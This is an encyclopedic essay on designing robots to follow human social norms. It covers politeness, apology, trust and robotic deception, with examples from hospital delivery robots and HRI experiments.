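# Trust, politeness, apology, teamwork and other human social values as design targets for robots

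## Social norms, social robots and design targets

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the field that studies how people and robots deal with each other and how to design robots for this. Its researchers come from engineering, computer science, psychology, design and sociology. Many of them are trying to build robots that follow human social norms by asking politely, apologising after a mistake, doing their share in a team and deserving the trust people put in them.

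Ordinary robotics can ignore most social norms. A robot that lifts a box in an empty warehouse has only physics to deal with, but when it brings the box to a worker, it also has to approach in a way the worker finds safe and appropriate. Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues (2024) point out in their textbook *Human–Robot Interaction* that a robot starts with none of the rules people find obvious, such as acknowledging that someone is there or answering "thank you" with "you're welcome", so a designer has to supply them.

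A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or other social signals. Honda's Asimo, developed from 2000 to 2018, had a full humanoid body. Nao is a humanoid that researchers can buy and program, so they often use it in experiments. Paro looks like a seal and invites people to treat it as a pet, and researchers have studied it in nursing homes. *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002) lists what social robots do: they express or perceive emotions, hold a dialogue, recognise other agents, maintain relationships, use natural cues such as gaze, show a distinctive personality, and may also learn social skills. Paro does only some of these things and does not talk.

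The category of social robots is loosely defined. Bartneck and colleagues concede that the first edition of their textbook focused on social robots and so obscured how people interact with robots in factories, disaster work and traffic. In the second edition, they count any robot that works alongside people as social in some sense. By this wider definition, a hospital delivery robot is social even though it was not designed for companionship.

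### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

Some hospitals use wheeled robots to carry linen, meals and medicines between wards. The Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* (2023) describes one model, TUG, hauling a meal cart out of the nutrition service. If such a robot had a speaker and a few sentences of speech, a single shift would bring most of the situations that make robot manners difficult. A patient on crutches might come the other way, a nurse who has to unload the robot might have no time, or the tray might be the wrong one.

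People in that corridor already have social norms for all of this. A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation, usually backed by approval or disapproval. Descriptive norms are what people in the group typically do, and injunctive norms are what they think one ought to do. The two can differ. For example, everyone on a ward may agree that visitors should stand aside for a bed, even though most visitors keep walking. A robot that copied those visitors would follow the descriptive norm but annoy people on the ward by breaking the injunctive one.

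Norms differ from values, laws and habits. A value is something a person holds to be good. It can be private and need not concern behaviour, whereas a norm exists only because a group shares it. The norm "knock before you enter a patient's room" applies the value of politeness to one situation. States make and enforce laws, and they turn some norms into law, but the usual penalty for breaking a norm is a disapproving look or a remark. Breaking a habit carries no such penalty, so nobody minds if a nurse who always takes the left-hand lift takes the right-hand one instead.

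### Robotiquette

"Robotiquette" is an early name for the aim of giving robots such norms. The South China Morning Post's *Rude robots need a lesson in manners* (2004) credited the idea to University of Hertfordshire scientists working on Cogniron, a European project to develop a robot companion for the home. Kerstin Dautenhahn, who led the Hertfordshire work, describes robotiquette in *Socially intelligent robots* (2007) as social rules for robot behaviour that people find "comfortable and acceptable".

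Dautenhahn (2004), in *Robots We Like to Live With?!*, argued against building a fixed set of social rules into robots, because no programmer could know the habits and preferences of every household. The paper proposed that a robot instead learn the rules of the house as a puppy does, by growing up in it. Researchers would first run user studies to find out what people like in general, then give the robot its basic manners in the laboratory. The family would adjust the rest at home.

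The user studies produced specific rules. In *Robotic etiquette*, Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2007) ran trials in which a robot fetched and carried things for people, and found that most participants disliked a head-on approach when they were sitting down. Later work has added more rules, but according to the review *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, no predetermined set of high-level conventions exists, and researchers have mostly hand-picked the ones they test. One team's rules for hallways would suit the hospital robot well enough: it should move to the right early to signal where it is going, keep as far from people as the width allows, and wait until a person has passed completely before driving on. The same review cites work on how the rules change with the place, so a robot should behave differently in a gallery, in a hallway and beside a vending machine.

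The two tests in Dautenhahn's definition, comfort and acceptance, measure how people respond to a robot, so a robot could pass both and still deliver the wrong medicine.

### Three kinds of design target

A designer who wants to build, say, a trustworthy robot may be aiming for a behaviour, a response or a property. The behaviour is that the robot says or does what a trustworthy person would. The response is that people trust the robot. The property is that the robot deserves to be trusted.

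Trust here means a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects them to go well. A designer might give the hospital robot a warm voice and have it announce that the ward can count on it, and the nurses might like the voice and stop checking the drawers. The design would then have produced the intended behaviour and response, but the robot would be no better at telling one ward from the next. If it mixed them up once in fifty trips, the design would have done harm, because the check that would have caught the error is gone. Nurses can also trust a robot too little. If a silent robot went a year without a mistake but the nurses still opened every drawer because the previous model was hopeless, the hospital would be paying staff to check a robot that deserves their trust.

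A hospital study suggests that designers only partly control how people respond to a robot. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied an autonomous delivery robot that nurses on the postnatal wards appreciated and those on the cancer wards hated. Some swore at it and kicked it. Boinot's summary of the study, *A robot as a co-worker?*, links the difference to the nurses' work. Postnatal staff faced fewer emergencies and juggled fewer tasks, and someone was always available to load the linen. If the pace of a ward can affect whether nurses like a robot, it can presumably also affect whether they trust and rely on it, though liking and trust are different. A 2015 nursing home study by Chang and Šabanović, recounted by Bartneck and colleagues, also suggests that the workplace matters. It reported that a single staff member who championed the Paro seal robot could lead more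 of the others to try it and make it work for them.

Designers also differ over how much it matters whether a robot really has the social property it displays. Fong and colleagues distinguish two ways of building a social robot. In biologically inspired design, the robot's internal workings simulate the social intelligence of living creatures. In functional design, the robot only needs to look socially intelligent from outside, for the practical reason that superficial competence, and even recorded speech, may be enough for a short encounter. A recording is surely fine for saying "you're welcome", but it is not enough for trust, because a nurse who relies on a robot to deliver medicine needs the medicine to arrive.

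Researchers have pursued seven human values in particular as targets of this sort: trust, apology, politeness, teamwork, personality, safety and ethics. (Apology is strictly an act; the value behind it is something like answering for one's mistakes.) For the hospital robot, the targets might look like this:

| Value | Behaviour | Response | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | It reports honestly when it is running late | Nurses hand it medicines | It reaches the right ward on time |
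| Apology | It says sorry for a wrong tray | Staff forgive it and go on using it | It makes that mistake less often |
| Politeness | It asks for help instead of demanding it | The nurse does not feel ordered about | It can tell a good moment from a bad one |
| Teamwork | It warns the ward of a blocked lift | Staff plan their work around it | It adapts its rounds to what the ward needs |
| Personality | It speaks in the same manner every day | People feel they know what to expect | Its conduct is stable across situations |
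| Safety | It slows down near people | People feel safe beside it | It is unlikely to injure anyone |
| Ethics | It refuses to give a visitor a patient's pills | People judge the refusal right | It can apply the rule to a case nobody foresaw |

### How researchers gather evidence

Each kind of target needs its own evidence. To measure responses, researchers usually use a questionnaire. Participants meet the robot and then mark how far they agree with statements such as "I found the robot friendly", or rate it on a scale between two opposites, such as scary and friendly. A weakness, as Bartneck and colleagues explain, is that participants can see what the researchers want to know and may shade their answers to please them or to look good. Participants who tick "I trust this robot" also may not trust it enough to act on that answer, for example by handing it morphine.

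Researchers also record what people do, such as where they look, how quickly they react and whether they step aside. Behaviour is harder to fake than what people say, but it is often harder to interpret. Bodily responses can be ambiguous too. Skin conductance rises with excitement, whether the cause is fear or enjoyment, and a 2014 study that measured it while people interacted with a Nao robot was not very conclusive. By 2024, few researchers used such bodily measures to study attitudes to robots.

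Questionnaire ratings can also fail to reflect changes in behaviour. The 2026 review *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* describes an experiment with Pepper, a humanoid robot. People did not touch Pepper when it only held out a hand or opened its arms, but far more did when it added a spoken invitation, such as an offer to shake hands. The touching made no difference to how likeable, intelligent or humanlike they rated the robot, so a researcher with only the ratings would have missed the change in behaviour.

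In many experiments, participants watch a video of a robot instead of meeting one. Researchers post the video on a crowdsourcing platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, pay each viewer a few dollars and quickly collect many answers, including from countries they could not easily visit. They have less control over these experiments, since a viewer may be on a crowded bus or clicking at random, so they add trick questions to catch inattentive viewers. Researchers disagree about whether a video can stand in for a live robot. Dautenhahn and colleagues argued in 2006 that the two were broadly equivalent. In 2007, Powers and colleagues found large differences in attitude between people who were with a robot and people who dealt with a remote one, and in 2011 Bainbridge and colleagues found that people had a more positive experience with a robot that was physically present. Bartneck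 and colleagues accept video for exploratory work and for populations that are hard to reach. Video is a greater problem in studies of trust, because someone watching a clip has nothing at stake if the robot fails.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The method shows how people would treat a robot with an ability it does not yet have, but it is not evidence that any robot has that ability. If a hospital robot in such a study apologises at the right moment, it is because the operator noticed the mistake. The operator also has to follow a script, or differences in the operator's behaviour will be confused with the differences the experiment is meant to test. Researchers should tell participants about the deception afterwards.

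To find out whether a robot has a property, researchers have to test the robot itself, often without participants. A simple example is speech recognition, where the standard score is the word error rate. This is the number of words the system substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words the person spoke. If someone says "Can you bring me a drink please" and the robot registers "Can bring me a pink sneeze", it has dropped one of the seven words and replaced two, an error rate of 3/7, or 43 per cent. Researchers can compare systems fairly by playing the same recordings to each. No comparable score exists for whether a gesture was well judged or a voice sounded sympathetic, so for those qualities researchers go back to asking people.

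Most laboratory experiments cover only about the first ten minutes of a person's acquaintance with a robot. Robots are still a novelty to most people, and Dautenhahn warned in 2004 that the novelty wears off quickly. Field trials, which put the robot where people live or work, can run for months, and people in them are free to ignore the robot. People also encounter it in groups, which can matter a good deal. In 2015, Brščić and colleagues found that children in a shopping mall abused a robot when they were together but not when they were alone, which an experiment with one child at a time would have missed. However, researchers have less control in field trials. The cancer and postnatal wards in the hospital Mutlu and Forlizzi studied differed in patients, workload and staffing, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the results.

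To isolate a cause, researchers randomly assign people to one of two versions of a robot, such as one that apologises and one that does not, and compare the results. They usually report a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the apology made no difference, and by convention they call a result significant when it is 0.05 or lower. P-values can change greatly when a study is repeated. Bartneck and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis by Cumming, which found that after a significant result, the p-value from a repeat of the study falls between 0.00008 and 0.44 in 80 per cent of cases. Participants are also very often university students, because they are easy to recruit, and a student's patience with a talking robot trolley may not predict a night nurse's.

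## The argument for giving robots human social norms

One way to set out the case for building human manners into robots is as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People respond to robots socially.
2. So what researchers know about how people deal with one another predicts what will work with robots.
3. Robots can produce the behaviour that human norms call for.
4. It is acceptable for a robot to produce that behaviour without the feelings or intentions a person would have behind it.

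Therefore, designers should aim to make robots follow human social norms.

The first two premises are about people, the third is about machines, and the fourth is ethical, so evidence for one gives little support to the others. In the second premise, "work" means only that people respond well to the robot.

### People respond to robots socially

The first evidence came from studies of computers. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University repeated experiments from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people. Based on the results, they proposed that people apply social rules to machines that give social cues, even when they know these are machines. This thesis is known as "computers are social actors" (CASA).

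The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure in order to repeat it. A desktop computer gave students 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date. It then gave them a twelve-question test, told them they had got eight right, and praised its own teaching. Afterwards, some students typed their ratings of the computer into the same machine, and others used an identical machine in another room. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks about their own performance than to a third party, and the students did the same for the computer. Those who answered on the machine that had taught them gave it an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other machine. The computer had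 no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer" instead of "I".

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed a decade of such experiments, in which people returned favours to computers, responded to a computer's "personality" and applied gender stereotypes to it. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2022) describes a 1997 experiment in which people who had learned facts from a computer with a male voice later judged that it knew more about technology than about romance. Those who had heard a female voice judged the reverse. Nass and Moon argued that people apply social rules mindlessly. A cue triggers a familiar habit, and people do not stop to ask whether it fits. They rejected anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, as an explanation because they thought it involved a conscious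 belief about the machine, which their participants did not hold.

Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that everyone has a social response to machines that behave socially, and that "thinking will not make it go away". They reasoned that for nearly all of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain has had no time to evolve a separate way of reacting to machines that do.

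HRI researchers adopted the thesis. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* calls it unsurprising that the tendency extends strongly to robots, since designers often make robots humanlike on purpose. This is a reasonable guess, but it needs testing in experiments with robots.

Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception of and Trust*, ran one in which people played a competitive scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The team analysed data from 60 people, 30 in each of two groups. Players took turns to find objects in a laboratory, and they believed that each object they found would earn them two dollars. With one group the robot behaved itself. With the other it broke four norms, which Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, sets out in full:

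- It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile" to reach an object.
- When it could not find its own red cup, it stole a similar one from the player's bin.
- It went on searching through half of the player's next turn.
- It made a loud noise when it found something, although the experimenters had told everyone that colleagues nearby needed quiet.

Players who met the rude robot reported trusting it less, enjoying the game less and feeling more discomfort. Sensors on their hands recorded bodily changes consistent with those reports.

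The result fits the first premise, but people would also trust a vending machine less if it kept their money, even though they don't expect manners from it. In the theft and the overrun, players lost something they thought they would be paid for, and a robot that drives into boxes may simply look badly made. Only the noise was almost entirely a matter of bad manners. Since everyone in the second group saw all four violations, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the rudeness on trust from the effect of the loss.

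Heyselaar repeated the 1994 politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original script. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants gave it on the same computer or a different one. Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a machine as social only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email, so a machine that taught and praised was new to them. Another possible explanation is that the original effect was a fluke or an overestimate, because that experiment had only ten people in each group. Later experiments with websites, smartphones and virtual characters did not find as strong an effect either. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that today's participants assume all computers share data online, which might have made them polite on both machines.

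The null result with a desktop computer weakens the universal claim, because 28 years of familiarity should have made no difference to a response that was automatic in everyone and immune to experience. That Stanford students were once polite to a computer is therefore not enough to infer that people will be polite to a hospital robot. The result does not refute the first premise, however, because the computer in the politeness experiment gave almost no social cues, whereas a social robot may turn towards people, greet them and hold out a hand.

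The novelty explanation would be a bigger problem for robot design than the fluke explanation. Heyselaar cites studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching but lost the advantage after three weeks, and another in which people's enthusiasm for a chatbot friend fell with each conversation. A hospital keeps a delivery robot for years, so if staff respond to it socially for only a month, the designer has to ask what purpose its manners serve after that.

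The share of people who respond socially also varies a lot from one robot to another. Clark and Fischer collect figures on how many people returned a robot's greeting. In a 2012 study, 97 per cent of children and teenagers returned the greeting of Robovie, a humanoid robot about as tall as a six-year-old. The figure was 78 per cent for a robot in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40 per cent for a talking robotic wheelchair in a laboratory study.

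Even so, a designer cannot avoid the problem by building a robot with no manners. *Välkky’s voyage on to a hospital ward* reports fieldwork in which patients commented that a robot was angry when it raised its arms, though presumably nobody had programmed it to show anger, and laughed at its dancing when it shuffled sideways. People who read a mood into an arm movement will also read one into a robot that drives past them in silence, so the first premise still holds in a modest form: many people respond socially to many robots, at least for a while.

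### Human interaction as a guide to robots

The second premise holds only if people respond to robots enough like they respond to each other for findings about human interaction to carry over. A social response alone is not enough, because people also respond socially to dogs, and human etiquette is not a guide to training dogs.

The 2016 review *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* concludes that, at a low level, people process the actions they see in much the same way whether a robot or a human performs them. This includes motor resonance, in which watching a movement activates the observer's own system for making it. Higher-order social thinking, however, depends on whether people believe the agent is natural or artificial. If this is right, human norms should be more useful for deciding how a robot approaches someone, where it looks and when it pauses than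 for handling gratitude, blame or forgiveness, which involve beliefs about the other party's mind.

Experiments on cheating suggest the same. Haring and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a cheating robot or a cheating human. Lawrence reports that players reacted more strongly to the robot's cheating and rated the robot as less warm and less competent than the human, and suggests that people may hold robots to a different set of norms. Other results are harder to reconcile. Short and colleagues found in 2010 that people credited a cheating robot with more of a mind. Korman and colleagues showed people videos of robots littering or jumping a queue and found that viewers tended to dismiss the offence as unintentional or implausible. In 2018 Irfan and colleagues reported two failed attempts to use a robot to reproduce social facilitation, the effect of other people's presence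 on how well someone performs a task.

Clark and Fischer, a psychologist and a linguist, offer an explanation for why findings about people apply only partly to robots. They argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a puppet. A depiction has three layers. Michelangelo's *David* has the block of marble, the part of the marble that viewers take as a picture of a man, and the biblical David they imagine. Honda's Asimo has the metal and plastic machine, the features that depict someone (the arms count, but the hinges in the elbows do not), and the character Asimo, who likes to kick a football. People can attend to any layer and switch quickly between them. A person playing with Asimo kicks the ball back to the character, then wonders about the machine's battery when the robot stops.

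Their main example is a conversation between Smooth, an English-speaking robot, and three Danes, whom they call Arne, Beth and Carl. When the robot said "Cheers!", Beth raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms to lift a drink. A moment later she spoke to Arne in Danish across the robot, which would be rude in front of an English-speaking guest. Arne inspected the robot's back and Carl watched from the side, and neither answered it. According to the media equation, all three should have responded as Beth first did, and Beth should have continued to do so.

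In Clark and Fischer's terms, Beth was a player and the men were non-players. The same distinction appears in a 2010 study by Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi, in which members of the public typed questions to a robot receptionist at a university. About half began with a greeting, and those people were also more polite, made more small talk and told the robot more about themselves. The rest used it as an information kiosk. This split is more useful to a designer than an average, because a courteous preamble suits people who greet the robot but wastes the others' time. The first line a person types gives the robot a fair indication of which group they belong to.

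The depiction account also predicts where human norms will not apply to robots. Clark and Fischer imagine a forklift driver who injures a man's arm. A bystander would rush to help the man, but if the forklift hit the robot Asimo, she would be in no hurry to contact its owner. They think people see most social robots as representatives of someone else, as a shop assistant represents a bakery. A pupil may blame a robot tutor for a mistake and still hold the school or the manufacturer responsible. A robot that apologises as if the fault were its own could obscure who is responsible.

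A weakness of the account is that it can explain opposite responses. If someone greets a robot, they have joined the pretence, and if they do not, they have declined to. Clark and Fischer interpret the pity people feel at a video of a man choking Pleo, a small dinosaur robot, as pity for the depicted dinosaur, but people would feel the same pity if they treated the robot itself as a creature. Some critics replied that robots form a category of their own in people's minds, and others that people caught up in an interaction treat a robot as an actual agent. The quick switches are better evidence for depiction, since someone who really took Smooth for a guest would hardly have talked across it.

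Kaptelinin and Dalli (2025) look to context for the source of a robot's sociality. On this view, the question "is the hospital robot social?" has no general answer. The same robot, running the same software, might be a helper on a calm ward, an obstacle on a frantic one and a mascot in the children's clinic. Nurses appreciated their delivery robot on the postnatal wards and kicked it on the cancer wards, which fits this view well. The greeting figures also seem to fit, but less clearly, because the robots and the people differed as well as the places. If context matters most, findings about people in general will predict little compared with findings about how staff on a particular ward treat porters, visitors and equipment.

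Researchers have not settled whether human norms are the right ones for robots to copy. Earlier experiments had each covered one specific scenario, so the 2023 paper *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* surveyed researchers on how they thought norm-following changes people's perception of robots in general, and on what would make a good general benchmark for a robot's social behaviour. An interactive session covered whether robots should follow human social norms or have their own, and whether a programmer can write the norms in or the robot must learn them from people. The survey gathered expert opinion, so it cannot show how a patient will react.

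The earlier experiments found that people view robots more favourably when the robots follow social norms than when they do not. Lawrence and colleagues similarly compared a well-behaved robot with a rude one. Neither comparison included a robot that followed a sensible norm made for robots. This matters for the second premise because the results support manners over rudeness, but not human manners over every alternative.

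### What the robot must be able to do

The third premise is easy to underrate because a robot can produce the words of almost any courtesy. Clark and Fischer wrote in 2022 that few robots could manage small talk, but language models can now produce plenty of it. To follow the norm "do not interrupt a nurse who is busy", however, a robot has to see that the nurse is counting tablets, know that this counts as busy, weigh the interruption against the meals getting cold, and act in time, all without help. In the scavenger hunt, a hidden experimenter controlled the robot for part of the game, so even its rude behavior was not entirely its own.

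A robot that can make polite requests but can't understand the replies they invite may be worse than one that can do neither. Clark and Fischer cite research finding that the more kinds of grammatically complex instruction a robot gives, the more complex the instructions people expect it to understand. A robot that says "Sorry to bother you, but would you mind helping me with the lift?" is likely to get a full sentence in return, perhaps with a question in it. If the robot can only process a press of the green button, a plainer request would work better for everyone.

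### Acting without the feeling

Suppose the robot can do all this and replies to a patient, "I am happy to help." The fourth premise concerns whether it matters that the robot is not happy.

In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue that deception does not require intent, so a robot can deceive people even if its designers only wanted it to be pleasant. They focus on the person deceived and ask whether the robot's appearance or behaviour has left that person with a false belief, such as that the robot can do more than it can, or that it thinks or feels. On their account, the deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, for instance by encouraging misplaced trust or by making a robot seem a fit companion for someone vulnerable.

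This makes the answer depend on who is listening. A nurse will probably hear "I am happy to help" as "go ahead", form no belief about the robot's mood and put the linen in. A confused patient who sees the robot every day may come to think of it as a friend. If she tells it that her chest hurts, and it replies that it is happy to help and then leaves, she may not press the call button. The word "help" is what makes the reply dangerous, because even a clear-headed patient who doesn't believe the robot is happy could assume that a machine offering help in a hospital can pass on a message.

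John Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, separates three things that people call robotic deception:

- **External state deception** is a false signal about the world outside the robot. The robot tells the ward that lunch is on its way when it is still in the kitchen.
- **Superficial state deception** is a signal that the robot has some inner state or capacity that it in fact lacks. "I am happy to help" belongs here.
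- **Hidden state deception** conceals a state or capacity that the robot does have. The robot turns its head away while a patient undresses, and a second camera goes on recording.

Danaher holds that hidden state deception is the serious kind and amounts to betrayal. He argues that superficial state deception is not best thought of as deception, based on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. On this view, outward behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of another's feelings, whether human or robot, so if a robot consistently behaves as a happy helper would, nobody is entitled to say that its happiness is fake.

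Many readers will find that hard to accept, because what people know about how a trolley works counts against its being happy. But the hospital robot does badly even by Danaher's own standard, which requires a robot's conduct to back up its words across many situations. The robot plays one cheerful line, in the same tone even if someone has just kicked it, and otherwise behaves like a trolley.

A different defence is that the words did not report a feeling. A receptionist who says "happy to help" at the end of a double shift is not lying, because everyone understands the phrase as part of the job. *Who's there?*, a 2023 reply to Clark and Fischer, goes further and argues that all social interaction, including between humans, involves depicting social roles. On this view, the phrase commits the speaker to being available and able to help, so a robot that is both can use it honestly. This seems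 the best reading of the nurse's case, but the defence fails in the case of the patient with chest pain, because the robot was not able to help.

Clark and Fischer's account suggests a further reply, that open pretence deceives nobody. People who chat with Kermit the Frog know there is a puppeteer. If people treat robots in the same spirit, a robot that says it is happy is no more lying than an actor who declares love on stage. Some evidence suggests that people do keep both the character and the machine in mind. In a 2003 study of an online forum for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, owners wrote that Aibo got angry or sad and that they cared about him, but 75 per cent of their postings also used words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

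The reply depends on what people believe. Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are mere depictions and sometimes that people conceive of them as depictions. Only the second claim can show that a robot isn't deceiving someone, and it has to be true of that particular person. In the Robovie study of 90 participants aged 9 to 15, 60 per cent said that Robovie had feelings and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it. Asked whether it was a living being, 14 per cent said yes, 48 per cent said no and the rest would not commit themselves. Clark and Fischer explain the apparent contradiction by saying that "Robovie" can mean the character, who has feelings, or the machine, which can be sold. They may be right, but a child who believed that the machine had feelings could give the same answers. Clark and Fischer acknowledge that what children understand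 about robots at each age is an open question.

Adults may be no clearer about it. *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* (Rueben, 2023) gives reasons to suspect that people observe their own thinking about robots poorly or not at all, so their reports of it may be incomplete or wrong. If so, a patient may not know whether they were only playing along, and a questionnaire cannot establish that they were.

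An open pretence about a robot's character can also leave people unaware of who controls the robot and what it records. A ventriloquist's audience can see who is doing the talking, but Clark and Fischer acknowledge that a robot's controls are hidden, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what it does. A patient may know that the robot is a machine but not that a technician can listen through it or that the hospital keeps the recordings. Joining in the pretence does not mean she has agreed to either.

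Some designers would prefer the pretence to be less open. According to *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, social robotics aims to build robots that users see as conversation partners rather than instruments. The closer a robot comes to this goal, the less its makers can count on users to remember that it is an instrument.

A robot may display a feeling it lacks, as long as the people likely to meet it will not rely on the display for anything the robot cannot deliver. "I am happy to help" is harmless in a linen room used only by staff. On a ward for people with dementia, "I carry linen. Press the red button for a nurse" is less charming but much safer, because patients might otherwise rely on the robot for help it cannot give.

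### Norms made for robots

The argument that survives is weaker than the original one. Human norms are a sensible first guess for how a robot should behave, because hospital visitors already know them and need no instructions. The guess is better for movement and timing than for anything that presupposes a mind, and it needs testing with the robot in question, on the ward where it will work, after the novelty has worn off. Designers therefore have a reason to start from human norms, but not to keep to them when a robot differs from a person in a way that matters to the norm.

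Robots don't need to follow the same norms as people about giving way. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor negotiate, partly because each has somewhere to be and neither wants to be the one who always steps aside. A robot has no pride to protect, so a hospital could have it wait for everyone unless its cargo is urgent. A robot carrying towels can wait for visitors to pass, but one carrying blood to an operating theatre should ask them to move, even if a porter would feel too junior to do the same.

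Other robot norms would follow from the ways people treat machines. Since many people do not want to treat a robot as a social partner, it might make short, civil requests and leave small talk until someone starts it. It should not be programmed to expect thanks or to act hurt when a nurse walks off while it is speaking. Since people hold someone behind the robot responsible for what it does, it should be able to tell them who that is. If a robot introduced itself by listing its operator, its recording equipment and the tasks it cannot perform, a patient could decide what to tell it and when to call someone else, though the same introduction would seem very odd from a human porter.

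The drawback of such norms is that people have to learn them, and someone who visits the hospital only once may not. But people have learned norms specific to machines before. Pedestrians know to get out of the way when a reversing lorry beeps, although beeping would not be polite in a person.

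## Trust in robots

Whatever norms a robot follows, the people around it have to decide how much to depend on it. When a nurse sends a patient's antibiotics upstairs with a hospital robot, she can no longer see them. If they go to the wrong ward, the patient misses a dose and the nurse has to explain why. A visitor who passes in the corridor may admire the same robot without trusting it with anything.

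An often-cited 1995 paper on organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. By this definition, a nurse who has a colleague check every delivery a robot makes trusts the robot very little, because the checks leave her barely vulnerable to its mistakes. John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition treats trust as an attitude instead of a willingness, but it also applies only where there is uncertainty and vulnerability. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, counts Lee and See's definition among the most thorough.

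Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named three grounds on which people trust someone:

- **Ability**: the other party has the skills the task needs.
- **Benevolence**: it wishes the truster well, and not only for its own gain.
- **Integrity**: it keeps to principles the truster accepts.

A hospital porter may have any of these qualities without the others. For example, he may know every corridor but resent the people on the ward, or be kind to everyone but get lost.

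Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, adapts the three grounds for trust to robots. Ability becomes reliability and expertise, benevolence becomes warmth and communication, and integrity becomes transparency and predictability. The change loses little for ability, but for benevolence it replaces a motive with a manner of behaving. A porter's warmth is a reason to trust him because it is some evidence that he would go out of his way for a patient. A robot speaks warmly because someone chose the recording, and it sounds just as warm even when it is going to the wrong ward. Predictability is also a poor substitute for integrity, because a robot could predictably send patients' conversations to an advertiser every evening.

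### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on the assumption that something will work, whatever one feels about it. If every porter is off sick, a nurse may have to rely on a robot she distrusts to bring up medicines. Another nurse may trust the robot completely but never rely on it, because her ward is next to the pharmacy. A hospital could therefore learn from a log of fifty deliveries a day that its nurses rely on the robot, but not whether they trust it.

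Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which means deserving trust and has more than one part. Engineers who study automation have mostly cared about performance, meaning whether the machine can do the job and does it consistently. Psychologists who study trust between people have cared more about morals, meaning whether the other person will take advantage. Rezaei Khavas describes work by Daniel Ullman and colleagues that combines the two, dividing performance trust into reliable and capable, and moral trust into sincere and ethical. A nurse could rate the hospital robot high on capability but low on sincerity, perhaps because it says it is nearly there when it is still two floors away.

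*The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust* (Cameron, de Saille and colleagues, 2021) criticizes most of the prominent work on trust in robots for measuring confidence in a machine's performance, even when the robot is doing a social job. It contrasts this with research on how people judge one another, which treats trust as mainly a matter of warmth and perceived intentions. On an older questionnaire, a participant might therefore tick "I trust the robot" because it seems friendly, and the researcher might record that she thinks it is reliable.

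Researchers score the same trust questionnaire in different ways. Some add up the 12 items of a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 to get one trust score, while others split them into separate scores for trust and distrust. Kristin Schaefer's 2013 scale comes in versions of 40 and 14 items. Schaefer found four candidate factors while developing it, but reduced them to one score. Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust measures performance trust and moral trust separately, and lets people mark that a word such as "sincere" does not fit the robot.

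Researchers also usually give the questionnaire only once, at the end, so they miss how trust rose and fell along the way. They can record people's behavior instead, but then they have to decide which actions count as trust. A nurse who hands the robot a tray of medicines may trust it, or she may just need her hands free.

### Whether a robot can betray anyone

Some philosophers would object to speaking of trust in robots at all. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Her example was Immanuel Kant, who was said to take his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If he had slept in one day, Baier wrote, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. For Baier, trusting people means accepting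 that they could harm us through ill will or indifference and expecting that they won't, which is why they can betray us and not merely disappoint us.

One argument is that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed, and that only something with a will can betray, because only it can bear a person goodwill or ill will. On this view, a nurse can rely on a hospital robot, which has no will, but to say that she trusts it is to talk about equipment as if it were a colleague. Automation researchers already partly accept this. Rezaei Khavas notes that they regard automated systems as having no motives and do not worry that one will exploit its user.

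One reply is that HRI researchers use "trust" in a weaker sense. Neither Mayer's definition nor Lee and See's requires the other party to have a will; it only has to do something that matters to a person who could be worse off as a result. A nurse can trust a robot in this sense, and the word is worth keeping because "reliance" describes what she does but not what she expects. However, this reply covers only trust in the robot's performance. If the robot has no motives, it can be neither sincere nor insincere, and a high score for sincerity describes only the impression it makes.

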